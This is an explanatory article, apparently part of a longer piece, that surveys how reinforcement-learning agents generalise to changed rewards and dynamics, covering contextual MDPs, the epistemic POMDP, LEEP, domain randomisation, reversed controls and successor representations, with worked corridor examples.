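# How reinforcement-learning agents generalise to tasks with new rewards and new dynamics

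## What it means for an agent's task to change

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by acting and observing the results. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it learns to make its total reward as large as possible. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) lists video games, robot arms, traffic control and nuclear fusion among the areas where researchers have built such agents.

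An agent can fail when it leaves the environment in which it trained. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) describes a legged robot that learned to walk on a tiled floor and now has to cross asphalt or carry cargo. The friction or weight has changed, so the robot's old gait may no longer keep it upright.

Generalisation is the study of how well agents cope with such differences, and it covers two problems. An agent may receive observations that look unfamiliar while the task's rules stay the same, or the rules themselves may change, because the goal is different or the agent's actions have new effects. Proposals for coping with changed rules fall roughly into four groups: training one policy robust enough for every variation, working out policies in advance for every possible reward, inferring the task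 from recent experience, and learning a model of the world to plan in.

### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of a single task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a tuple of six parts, written here in slightly different letters as (S, A, P, ρ, R, γ). S is the set of states, where a state includes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. A is the set of actions. P is the dynamics, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The starting distribution ρ gives the probability of beginning in each state, and the reward function R gives the number that the agent tries to accumulate. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward is worth now. "Markov" refers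 to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … . The agent's aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. In a single MDP, at least one optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, a classical result restated in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021). This no longer holds when the task can vary without the agent's knowledge.

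### Families of tasks

Describing a change of task requires a model that includes more than one task. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced such a model in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. Their motivating example is a website whose visitors differ in age, gender, location and device. Different kinds of visitor react differently to the same pages, so each kind amounts to a separate Markov decision process (MDP). The kind of visitor is the context. A contextual MDP is a tuple (C, S, A, M), where C is the set of contexts and M assigns to each context c an MDP with the shared states S and actions A but its own dynamics, reward function and starting distribution.

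In this model the context stays fixed for a whole episode. In Procgen, for example, a suite of video games from OpenAI, the context is the random seed that determines each level. The standard protocol trains an agent on 200 levels and then tests it on levels from the full range. Other models let the context change within an episode. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) deals with contexts that change from step to step.

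In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also let the context determine the observation, meaning what the agent sees of a given state. A context can therefore change four things, all of which appear in their example of a self-driving car. A different town changes the starting state, weather and time of day change what the cameras record, a different road surface changes the dynamics, and a different destination changes the reward.

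A task change is a change of reward or dynamics that can alter the correct action in the same state. For example, a self-driving car has to brake sooner for a crossing on ice than on a dry road, even at the same speed and distance, because the dynamics are different. A new destination changes the reward, so the car may have to turn left where it used to turn right. In an input shift, the agent meets different observations, but the correct action for each stays the same. The car should brake for a pedestrian just ahead at both noon and dusk, although the two camera images have little in common. Starting from another street may bring the car to a junction it has never seen, but it doesn't change which way the car should turn there.

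Researchers often call both kinds of change "distribution shift", which Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, explains as a difference between how the training data and the deployment data arise. Two of Lyle's examples show how broad the term is. When a hospital replaces an imaging device, the scans look different but the correct diagnoses stay the same. When a person's taste in films changes with age, the correct recommendation changes even though the film and the viewer are the same. Better image recognition may well solve the first problem, but it would not help with the second.

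The test works only if the context is kept separate from the state. Kirk and colleagues define a contextual MDP as one large process in which each state pairs an ordinary state with a context. Under this definition, no two contexts share a state, so every task change becomes an unfamiliar input. Beukman and colleagues report that the predominant approach in practice also gives the agent the context as part of the state, so that floor friction is listed alongside joint angles. This is valid, but it hides the fact that the agent has to learn how the right action varies with the context. Hallak and colleagues object for a different reason, which is that the merged process consists of unconnected parts because an agent never changes context within an episode.

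Not every change in reward or dynamics matters. Doubling all the rewards, for example, does not change the best policy. Beukman and colleagues describe goals as circles on a plane, with a reward for entering the circle that belongs to the current context. If the circles overlap, an agent that does not know the context can go to the overlap and lose little, but if they are separate, it has to visit them in turn.

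Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) make this contrast precise in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*. They rescale returns to a fixed range and consider how far a context-blind policy, which sees only the state, falls short of the best possible return in each context. The contexts are non-overlapping if the largest shortfall stays above some fixed positive number for every such policy, and overlapping if a well-chosen policy can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. In their benchmark, variations in gravity or in the strength of a walking robot's motors count as overlapping, while a reversal of the motors counts as non-overlapping. They assigned these labels partly from how well strong context-blind agents performed, so the labels are practical judgements rather than proven results.

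Research on generalisation has studied input shift more than changes in reward or dynamics. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the state, mostly by changing where and how an episode starts, and 29 vary the observation. Only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics. Ten vary only the observation, one varies only the dynamics, and none varies only the reward. This is because changing a simulator's appearance or layout is easier than making its physics adjustable, and a changed reward raises the further question of how to tell the agent about it. The count dates from 2021, and benchmarks with sharply changed dynamics have appeared since, including that of Benad and colleagues.

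### A corridor with three cells

A small example shows what a task change does to an agent. The agent starts at B in a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, and can step left or right. A reward of 1 lies at A or C with equal probability, and the agent cannot see which. The discount is 0.9 for each step after the first, and the episode ends only when the agent reaches the reward.

An agent that knows where the reward lies walks straight to it and earns 1.

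An agent with a memory but no such knowledge picks a direction, say right. Half the time it finds the reward at C and earns 1. Otherwise it finds nothing there, concludes that the reward must be at A, and walks back through B. It reaches A on its third step, when the reward is worth 0.9² = 0.81. On average it earns (1 + 0.81)/2 = 0.905.

Without memory, the agent must choose its action from its current cell alone. At A or C, it should go back to B if the episode has not ended. The choice at B is harder because the agent cannot tell the third step from the first. An agent that always goes right from B earns 1 when the reward is at C. When the reward is at A, it moves between B and C forever and earns nothing, so its average is 0.5.

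It does better to act at random. Let p be the probability of going right from B, and V the expected return when the reward is at C. A wrong turn costs two steps and puts the agent back where it began, so

V = p + (1 − p) × 0.81 × V, which gives V = p / (1 − 0.81(1 − p)).

When the reward is at A, the same formula holds with p and 1 − p exchanged. The average of the two is highest at p = ½, where each equals 0.5/0.595, or about 0.840. These two contexts are non-overlapping by Benad and colleagues' definition, because a memoryless agent falls short by at least 0.159 in one of them whatever p is. The ranking is typical. Ghosh and colleagues point out that when an agent is unsure which MDP it is in, the best policy generally needs memory, and the best memoryless policy is generally random.

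So far the context has changed the reward, but it can also change the dynamics. Suppose the agent knows that the reward is at C, but in half of the episodes the controls are swapped without its knowledge, so that the "right" button moves it left. Benad and colleagues compare this to borrowing a laptop whose trackpad scrolls the wrong way. An agent with memory first presses "right", which takes it to C half the time. Otherwise it ends up at A, infers the swap, and presses "left" twice to reach C on the third step. It again earns 0.905 on average.

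An agent without memory is worse off when the controls are uncertain than when the reward moves, because at a dead end such as A it can no longer tell which button leads out. If pressing towards the wall leaves the agent where it is, choosing between the two buttons with equal probability at every step earns about 0.791.

| Agent | Reward at A or C | Controls normal or swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the context | 1 | 1 |
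| Has memory | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Memoryless, tosses a fair coin at B (and, with doubtful controls, at A) | 0.840 | 0.791 |
| Memoryless, always chooses "right" at B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### How the agent finds out

The gap between 1 and 0.905 comes entirely from what the agent knows at the start, so it matters how the agent learns the context. It can receive the context directly, as the coordinates of the goal, the friction of the floor or a label that reads "swapped". It can see the context in its observation, as it would if the reward were visible at one end of the corridor. Or the context can be hidden, and the agent must infer it from the consequences of its own actions.

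An agent can use a visible context only if it has learned to interpret it. Ghosh and colleagues treat the agent's uncertainty about that interpretation as another kind of hidden context, and call the resulting problem the epistemic POMDP.

A contextual MDP whose context is hidden is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP adds to the MDP a set of observations and a rule that links them to the states. The agent cannot observe the whole state, so to act well it has to use the history of its observations and actions. The agent's belief is a compact summary of that history: the probabilities it assigns to the possible contexts given what it has observed. When the agent takes action a in state s and lands in s′, it multiplies its old probability for each context by the probability of that transition in that context, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the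 reward depends on the context, it also multiplies by the probability of the observed reward in that context before rescaling.

In the corridor, one step is enough for the agent to learn whether the controls are swapped, so its belief jumps from ½ to certainty. In most environments, one step is not enough. Suppose the floor is slippery and each button moves the agent the wrong way one time in five. The agent presses "right" at B and slides to A. This happens with probability 0.8 if the controls are swapped and 0.2 if they are normal, so the belief that they are swapped rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the agent then presses "left" and moves right, the belief rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), about 0.94.

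An agent can also detect altered controls, such as swapped buttons, from how it moves, but it can detect a moved reward only from the rewards it receives. The agents that Benad and colleagues built infer the context from past states, actions and changes of state, without using rewards. That is reasonable in their experiments, where the reward function is the same in every context, but an agent of this design has no direct way to notice that a goal has moved.

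The agent also needs an initial belief about where the reward lies. If the reward lies at C nine times in ten and the agent knows this, it goes right first and earns 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.981 on average. If the agent believes this but the reward lies at A nine times in ten, the same behaviour earns 0.829. Hallak and colleagues prefer to assume no distribution over contexts, and even allow an adversary to choose them. They compare the agent with one that always knows the context, and note that some loss is certain in every episode until the agent has identified the context. In the corridor with even odds, this loss averages 0.095 an episode, or 95 over a thousand episodes, and longer training does not reduce the average.

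### What counts as "zero-shot"

Much of the research on new tasks is labelled "zero-shot". Researchers who use the term broadly agree that the agent gets no practice at the new task, but they disagree about what may be new about the task and what the agent may do when it encounters it.

Kirk and colleagues call generalisation zero-shot when an agent trains on one set of contexts and is tested on others, with no further training and no data from the test contexts in advance. The contexts may differ in any of the four respects. The agent is judged on its return within a single episode, during which the policy may use everything it has seen so far. The corridor agent that goes right, finds nothing and turns round therefore counts as zero-shot. The definition places no other restriction on the method, so an agent that plans its route would also qualify. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in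 Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses the same idea, with separate distributions of contexts for training and evaluation.

Di Ventura and colleagues instead define zero-shot reinforcement learning to cover only new rewards, with the dynamics unchanged, which excludes tasks with swapped controls. Given a new reward function, the agent must produce a good policy without fine-tuning, explicit planning or "substantial computation". They rule out fine-tuning and planning because both create behaviour that was not already encoded in what the agent had learned. They admit that the limit on computation is vague, and offer "instant extraction" as the strictest version, in which the computation needed to obtain the policy must not grow with the number of policies the agent has encoded. Feeding the new reward into a network trained to accept one meets this requirement, but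 searching through a set of policies, as one can with successor features (the expected discounted sum of future features under each policy), does not, though many researchers would still call it zero-shot.

Excluding planning is a choice of terminology, because an agent that learns the reward is at A and plans the route from an accurate map receives the same reward of 1 as an agent that had already stored the route. Whether an agent has enough time and compute to plan, and whether its map is accurate, are separate questions.

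*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2025) uses a still broader definition, which allows changes in rewards or dynamics provided that the agent copes within its first episode. For example, a smart thermostat that learned to hold a building at 22°C might now have to hold it at 18°C. Jeen calls coping with this change in reward task generalisation. ("Task" here means only the reward, a narrower sense than in "task change".) If the thermostat trained in a residential building and must now hold an office at 22°C, the dynamics have changed, and Jeen calls this dynamics generalisation. Jeen also accepts methods that receive a small number of reward-labelled states at test time to infer the new reward. The thesis also describes as zero-shot a heating controller that starts with no prior data and first spends 180 minutes collecting some in the building it will control. This is a much looser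 use of the term than that of Kirk and colleagues, who exclude exactly this kind of data.

A middle position allows the agent a short trajectory from the new task. Benad and colleagues' agents keep a sliding window of their most recent transitions and condition their actions on a summary of it, while their network weights stay fixed. This fits Kirk and colleagues' definition because the window fills up during the test, but it does not fit Di Ventura and colleagues' definition, which does not allow for changed dynamics.

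An agent that uses such a window adapts within an episode by changing its memory, not its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on the new task, and usually takes many episodes. In typical meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains over many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. Jeen distinguishes this from zero-shot work for a similar reason, since it usually allows several episodes of adjustment. In the corridor, an agent that turns round at C has adapted, but it starts the next episode knowing no more than it did at the start of this one. An agent that plays five hundred episodes with the reward always at A, and updates its weights until it goes left immediately, has learned by fine-tuning, and it earns 1 for as long as the reward stays there.

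## One fixed policy trained on many variations

The most direct way to prepare an agent for new tasks is to train one policy on many variations of a task and then deploy it unchanged. A neural network trained on the same task under thousands of lighting conditions, layouts and floor surfaces can't do well by memorising each one, so it has to rely on what stays the same across them. Image classifiers handle new photographs for much the same reason, and they don't need a description of each photograph first.

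Kirk and colleagues add some practical reasons. Reinforcement-learning agents often need too much data, and are too unsafe while learning, to train in the real world. Most training therefore has to happen in simulation or on recorded data, and the policy has to be reasonably good from the moment it is deployed, even if the agent will go on learning afterwards. When the stakes are high enough to call for an audit, a fixed policy also needs only one, while a changing policy may need another expensive audit after each update.

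### Where the variation comes from

Data augmentation alters observations the agent has already collected, for example by cropping or recolouring images, and trains the agent on the altered copies. The copies provide extra data and push the network to give the same output for every version of an image. One method in the survey, RCAN, trains a network to translate any rendering of a scene back into a standard one, so that the policy receives only the standard version. The designer must know an alteration that leaves the right action unchanged. For a self-driving car, recolouring buildings is harmless, but recolouring traffic lights can change the right action, as can mirroring the image, which turns a left-hand bend into a right-hand one.

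The timing of augmentation matters more for agents than for image classifiers, because an agent's performance during training determines what data it collects. Strong augmentation early in training can hold the agent back. A method called SECANT avoids this by training an expert with weak augmentation, then training a second policy to imitate the expert under strong augmentation.

Regularisation discourages complicated policies. Weight decay keeps the network's weights small, dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend on particular combinations of them, and an information bottleneck limits how much of the observation can influence the action. The assumption is that the simplest policy that works in training will also work elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues describe an experiment on the platform game CoinRun in which several such techniques each improved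 performance, but combining them all worked only slightly better than using one alone. This suggests that they address similar causes of failure.

A network can also learn an invariant representation, an internal summary of the observation that leaves out irrelevant detail. It is hard to define which details are irrelevant. Methods based on bisimulation treat two states as alike if they give the same rewards and lead to states that are themselves alike. Under another criterion, two states are alike if the best policy behaves similarly in both and in the states that follow. These methods assume that the features that varied between training contexts are the ones that will vary later. If colour varied in training but friction did not, the network had no chance to learn how to handle changes in friction.

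Procedural generation creates the variation with a program that builds each level of a game from a random seed. On the Procgen benchmark, the agent sees a small colour image, chooses one of 15 actions and trains for 25 million steps. The levels differ in appearance and layout, and the test levels come from the same generator as the 200 training levels.

Domain randomisation varies the parameters of a simulator, such as friction, mass or the position of a camera. Unlike image augmentation, it can vary the dynamics. Roboticists use it to train policies for the real world, assuming that reality falls inside the simulated range and that one policy can cope with the whole range. Some related methods train for the worst case in the range instead of the average. Either way, training becomes harder and needs more data as the range widens.

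### One mapping for every context

These techniques all assume that a single policy, a fixed mapping from the current observation to an action, can earn close to the best possible return in every context. (If the context is hidden, this means that the contexts overlap, in the sense of Benad and colleagues.) The contexts may then differ in what the agent sees, but the same response to each observation is good enough in all of them, so anything new amounts to an input shift.

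Kirk and colleagues discuss a condition of this kind under the name "Principle of Unchanged Optimality". They find it much easier to verify, at least intuitively, when only the appearance or layout of a task varies. When the reward varies, this is often difficult or impossible, so researchers usually give the policy a description of its goal.

That works because a visible context makes the assumption true. If a label on the controls reads "swapped", one fixed mapping can include the rule "press left when the label reads swapped and the goal is on the right". *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses an agent that receives the true context at every step as the upper bound in its comparisons, and likens training with a hidden context to domain randomisation.

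The assumption can also hold when the context is hidden, if one cautious policy does well enough in every context. A legged robot that takes short, slow steps may manage on tiles, asphalt and wet grass without detecting which surface it is on. It will be slower on the tiles than a robot that can identify the surface, and whether that matters depends on the task.

A cautious policy can miss out on a lot of reward, though. Ghosh and colleagues construct a problem with two equally likely worlds, in which an agent can stay put or use one of two switches. Staying put always earns 0. In one world the first switch earns 1 and the second loses 2, and in the other world these rewards are swapped. Either switch loses 0.5 on average, so an agent without memory does best by always staying put, even though that is the wrong choice in both worlds. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that remembers the result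 of its first try loses 0.5 on average on that try and earns 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 8.5. An agent that knew the world from the start would earn 10.

A policy that is optimal in almost every context may also be a bad choice. In another of their examples, pressing a switch gives a reward of 1 in most worlds and a large penalty in a few. If the penalty is 199 and applies in one world in a hundred, always pressing is optimal with 99% probability but loses 1 per step on average. Pressing at random half the time loses half as much.

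The assumption fails when the context is hidden and no single response is good enough, as in the corridor with the reward at an unknown end. More training on the same contexts doesn't help in such cases, because the current observation doesn't show which context the agent is in.

### How limited training hides the context

The agent in the corridor cannot see something that matters. Ghosh and colleagues argue that an agent that sees everything can be in the same position because it has trained on a limited number of contexts.

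The paper's example is a robot that must find the otter enclosure in a zoo to feed the otters. It can peek through the windows of the habitats, which finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that always marks the enclosure clearly. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so standard training teaches it to use the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek. Because the map contains all the necessary information, there is a single policy that is right in every zoo, and the robot would learn it with enough training zoos. With only a few, the policy that does best in training does worse than peeking in new zoos.

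The same thing happened in an experiment with FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures in ten classes. The agent sees one picture and guesses its class. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent keeps guessing on the same picture until it is right or has made 20 attempts. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. On a new picture, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess at every attempt, because its policy was deterministic and the picture had not changed. They compared the DQN agent with one that guessed at random after its first failure and one that tried the classes in order from most to least likely. All three performed equally well in training, but the DQN agent did worst on new pictures.

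A rough calculation shows how many wrong guesses an agent can add by repeating its mistakes. Suppose the first guess is right for nine new pictures in ten. An agent that keeps repeating the same wrong guess makes 20 wrong guesses on one picture in ten, or 2 per picture on average. Guessing at random after the first failure lowers the average to about 0.88. Never repeating a guess lowers it to 0.5, even if the agent cannot rank the remaining nine classes.

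An ordinary image classifier gets one guess per picture, so its best strategy is to name the most likely class. A reinforcement-learning agent can try again after seeing the results of earlier attempts, so a policy that ignores those results wastes information.

Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a general result. They start with a prior probability for every possible MDP and update it on the training data D, which gives each MDP M a posterior probability P(M | D). In the clothing example, each M is a different rule for labelling pictures, and several rules can fit the training pictures but disagree about new ones. They then define a game in which every episode begins by drawing one M from the posterior. The agent sees the state as usual but is not told which M it is in. They call this game the epistemic POMDP because M is hidden by the agent's limited knowledge, not by its sensors.

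Their central proposition is that a policy's return in this game equals its expected return at test time:

J_epistemic(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ],

where J_M(π) is the return of π in M, and the true MDP is assumed to come from the prior. The proof takes a line or two, because both sides average the same returns over the same posterior. The proposition therefore doesn't help anyone to calculate the posterior, and it depends on the prior being right. What it does is carry established results about POMDPs over to generalisation. Even when the agent can see everything, the best policy for new contexts usually needs a memory or, failing that, some randomness, as it did in the corridor.

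How random the policy should be depends on how unsure the agent is. In the guessing game without discounting or a time limit, the best memoryless policy chooses each class with a probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability. If one class has probability 0.8 and another 0.2, the agent should choose them two-thirds and one-third of the time, and it then makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average. An agent with memory averages only 0.2, because it never repeats a wrong guess.

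Many training algorithms already use an entropy bonus, which rewards some randomness in the agent's actions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this is not a reliable solution, because the bonus does not vary with what the agent knows. For example, a maze-solving agent may need to act decisively in mazes like those it trained on and more randomly in unfamiliar ones.

This difficulty can arise even on a benchmark with no distribution shift, because the agent has seen too few contexts in training. The new zoos and new pictures come from the same distribution as the training ones, as do the test levels in Procgen.

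### LEEP

Calculating a posterior over whole games is infeasible, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP).

1. Draw several random samples, with replacement, from the training levels. The samples overlap but differ, and each represents one guess at what the full game is like. The experiments used four.
2. Train a separate policy on each sample with PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.
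3. While training, penalise each policy for departing from a combined policy.
4. Form the combined policy by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any of the policies gives it, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The agent uses this policy at test time.

LEEP's last step gives substantial weight to an action even if only one policy strongly favours it. Suppose three policies go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9. Averaging them would give left a probability of 0.7, whereas LEEP gives left and right equal probability. This makes sense if the fourth policy may have trained on the levels most similar to the new one.

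Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games in which earlier work had found a large gap between training and test performance. LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish with less variation between runs. The gap was smaller for LEEP than for PPO in all four games. When the researchers cut the Maze training levels to 50, PPO's return on new levels fell as training went on and ended below that of the untrained, random policy. LEEP did not show this decline.

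Further tests on Maze and Heist suggest that the gains come from the way the policies are linked. Four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, and so did a version of LEEP that used the average instead of the maximum. These results fit the theory, although four samples approximate a posterior only crudely, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantees behind LEEP also cover only memoryless policies. LEEP can hedge between several possibilities, but it lacks the ability that made the best clothing agent so effective, which is ruling out a possibility after a failure.

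### When the controls are reversed

More training levels would eventually solve the zookeeper's problem, but they would not help when a hidden context reverses the effect of an action, which Benad and colleagues call actuator inversion.

If a mass on a line has to return to the centre, a sensible policy with normal controls pushes it back with a force of −x at position x. With reversed controls, the policy must send the opposite command, +x. A policy that averages the two commands outputs zero everywhere and never moves the mass. By contrast, averaging a policy for weak gravity with one for strong gravity may well produce a tolerable policy for gravity in between.

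The benchmark of Benad and colleagues includes both kinds of change. They trained each agent on 20 contexts and tested it on 20 new contexts inside the training range and 20 outside it. The scores in the table combine training and new contexts, on a scale where 1 is the top of each environment's range of returns.

| Agent | What it knows about the context | One policy can serve all contexts | No single memoryless policy can |
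|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Nothing, and it has no memory | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Amago | Whatever it can infer from the episode so far | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Context added to the state | The true context | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| DMA*-SH (their own method) | Whatever it can infer from recent transitions | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Domain randomisation did as well as an agent given the true context in environments where one policy can serve every context, but its score fell by two-fifths where no such policy exists. Part of that fall is built in, because the environments were grouped partly by how well context-blind agents performed in them. But the recurrent agent, Amago, scored the same in both groups without being given the context either. This is good evidence that the domain-randomised agent needed memory in the second group. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Amago uses a different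 learning algorithm and a much larger network. Benad and colleagues also single out Amago's performance on the training contexts and on new contexts inside the training range, so its combined score may overstate how well it generalises.

DMA*-SH even beat the agent that received the true context, so that agent's performance is not an upper bound. Giving the network the true context guarantees that a good policy exists, but the network still has to learn it. Here the right command is minus the product of the position and the sign of the controls (1 if normal, −1 if reversed), and ordinary networks are better at adding their inputs than at multiplying them. DMA*-SH has multiplication by the context built in, because a second network generates some of the policy's weights from the inferred context.

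Benad and colleagues prove that a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can't represent such a product exactly over a continuous range of contexts. But two ReLU units are enough to represent a simple reversal, where the context c is either 1 or −1. If the position x lies between −1 and 1, they can compute |x + c| − 1, which equals x when c is 1 and −x when c is −1. So for two-way reversals, the advantage of DMA*-SH must lie in how easily the network learns.

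### Randomisation with a memory

Supporters of domain randomisation reply, reasonably, that a policy trained on randomised tasks can have a memory. The best-known example is OpenAI's robot hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). A conventional solver worked out the sequence of moves, and the learned policy had to carry them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube over in the hand.

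*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* describes a policy trained only in simulation, with a method called automatic domain randomisation. Training starts in a single simulated environment that roughly matches the real robot. Every physical parameter, such as friction or the size of the cube, has a range that at first contains one value. The algorithm repeatedly sets one parameter to an end of its range, draws the others at random from their ranges and records how well the policy does. It widens the range at that end if the average result is above an upper threshold, and narrows it if the average is below a lower threshold. The task therefore gets harder only as fast as the policy improves. The policy is a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and it never receives the values of the physical parameters.

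The wider ranges improved performance on the real hand in a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions. Akkaya and colleagues trained one policy on hand-chosen ranges and another on automatic ones, for the same length of time. In simulation, the policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes in a row out of a possible 50, and the one with automatic ranges averaged 40.5. On the real hand, they averaged 2.7 and 13.3 respectively, and a policy trained for much longer with automatic ranges averaged 32.0. These averages come from only ten trials each, but the differences are large.

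The best policy for the cube trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. In ten trials on the real hand, it completed half of a standard scramble six times and the full scramble twice. Scrambling a solved cube is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one. In these trials, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the policy completed half the scramble twice and never completed the full scramble.

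Akkaya and colleagues then looked for signs that the policy was adapting within an episode. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took longest, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds each, some 1.6 seconds faster. When they erased the network's memory partway through, the next flip was slower, but the policy then recovered. When they changed the physics without warning, flips became slower and failures more common, but both effects faded. When they disabled a joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined, although the policy never quite caught up with one that had the broken joint from the start.

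Erasing the policy's memory slowed it much less than starting from scratch did. Akkaya and colleagues say this is because the cube was by then lying in a better position. By the same reasoning, some of the improvement over the first few flips must come from the cube's position rather than from learning. The memory tests are more convincing evidence of learning, because erasing the memory changes nothing else.

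They also trained a small separate network to read physical parameters from the policy's memory. At the start of an episode, this network did little better than chance, but within seconds it was right more than 80% of the time about whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy for the cube's mass was only 50–60%, perhaps because mass has less effect on how the hand turns the cube. The policy had learned to measure its surroundings, at least where that was useful, without being trained to.

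Akkaya and colleagues suggest that when the training environments are too varied for the network to store a separate solution for each, it learns a general way of finding out which environment it is in, because that works better. Meta-reinforcement learning is designed to produce the same result.

The reply is a strong defence of varied training, but it drops the assumption that the policy always acts the same way in the same state. A recurrent policy has fixed weights, but it bases each action on the whole episode so far, so it can act differently in the same state once it has learned more. In effect it infers its task from experience. The hand also faced only limited changes in its task. Its physics varied within continuous ranges, such as gravity between 6 and 14 m/s², and training never reversed its controls. The policy did not have to discover changes in the reward, since each new goal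 was part of its input. The hand kept turning and flipping the cube when it wore a rubber glove, when some of its fingers were strapped together, and when someone poked it with a plush giraffe, but Akkaya and colleagues did not measure how well it performed under these conditions.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Kirk and colleagues concluded that purely procedural benchmarks such as Procgen give researchers too little control over what varies between levels. Researchers can choose how many seeds to use for generating training levels, but little else. If an agent fails on a new level, they cannot tell from the seed whether the layout, the colours or the number of enemies caused the failure. They also cannot easily test particular kinds of generalisation. For example, an agent might train with various levels of friction under normal gravity, and with various strengths of gravity under normal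 friction. Testing how it copes when friction and gravity are both low requires separate control of each.

They recommend combining variety generated by a program with the researcher's control over the factors under study. MiniHack, a toolkit for building small game worlds, already allows this. They also suggest reporting separate results for different kinds of test, because a single average can hide a complete failure on one of them.

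Their other main complaint is that research neglects variation in rewards. A general-purpose agent will have to pursue goals it did not train on, and techniques borrowed from image recognition help little with that. They call for benchmarks with goals that involve more than reaching a target position, and suggest instructions in ordinary language as a promising direction. They also recommend more work on agents that adapt within a single episode, a recommendation that the guessing experiment, the reversed controls and the robot hand all support.

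A recent benchmark by Benad and colleagues has the separately controlled factors that Kirk and colleagues asked for, but it does not vary the reward. Benad and colleagues warn that their method may be less effective when the context changes the reward.

*Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins and colleagues, 2026) keeps the dynamics and the reward fixed and changes only what the agent sees, a pure case of input shift. Its solution is an extreme form of invariance in which the policy receives no observations, only the history of its own actions and rewards. If the reward falls after a turn of the wheel, the policy corrects the steering. Because the policy never sees the scene, a change in the scene's appearance doesn't affect it, and a policy trained on a flat, top-down racing game could drive the same track in a three-dimensional version without further training.

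In three test environments, the policy that ignores observations earned between 66% and 95% as much reward as one that could see the full state. It needs an informative reward at every step, during deployment as well as in training, which many real tasks cannot provide. It also needs a memory, even though the task never changes. In a task where the reward depends on the distance to a target, one reward reveals how far away the target is but not in which direction, so the agent has to try a few moves to find out. This becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows. Byrd and colleagues found that the policy earned 97% of the best possible reward when the target lay on a plane, but only 57% in six dimensions, where an agent that could see its position still earned 99%.

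## Learning the environment once, then deriving a policy for any reward

When only the reward changes, the environment stays the same. If the prize in a maze moves to another room, the walls are where they were and every action still leads to the same place. An agent could therefore learn how the maze works before anyone tells it what to look for. Much of the research on zero-shot reinforcement learning relies on this idea.

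*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) describes a trivial way to prepare an agent for any reward, which is to list every possible reward function to some level of precision and learn the best policy for each. The list would be far too long, so practical methods have to exploit what the policies share. For example, an agent that can get from a to b and from b to c has already learned much of what it needs to get from a to c.

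### Where a policy goes and what it earns there

The separation of dynamics from reward goes back to the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. Suppose the reward r(x) depends only on the state x in which the agent arrives. For a given policy, let M(s, a, x) be the expected discounted number of visits to x after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. A visit on the first step counts as 1, a visit on the second as γ, and so on. Each visit to x earns r(x), so

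Q(s, a) = Σₓ M(s, a, x) r(x),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. M depends on the dynamics and the policy, and r is the only part that depends on the reward.

The three-cell corridor shows how useful this is. Suppose that reaching either end now closes the episode, whether or not there is a reward there. The agent starts in the middle, so its first press settles everything, and it can store where each press leads:

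| First press | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

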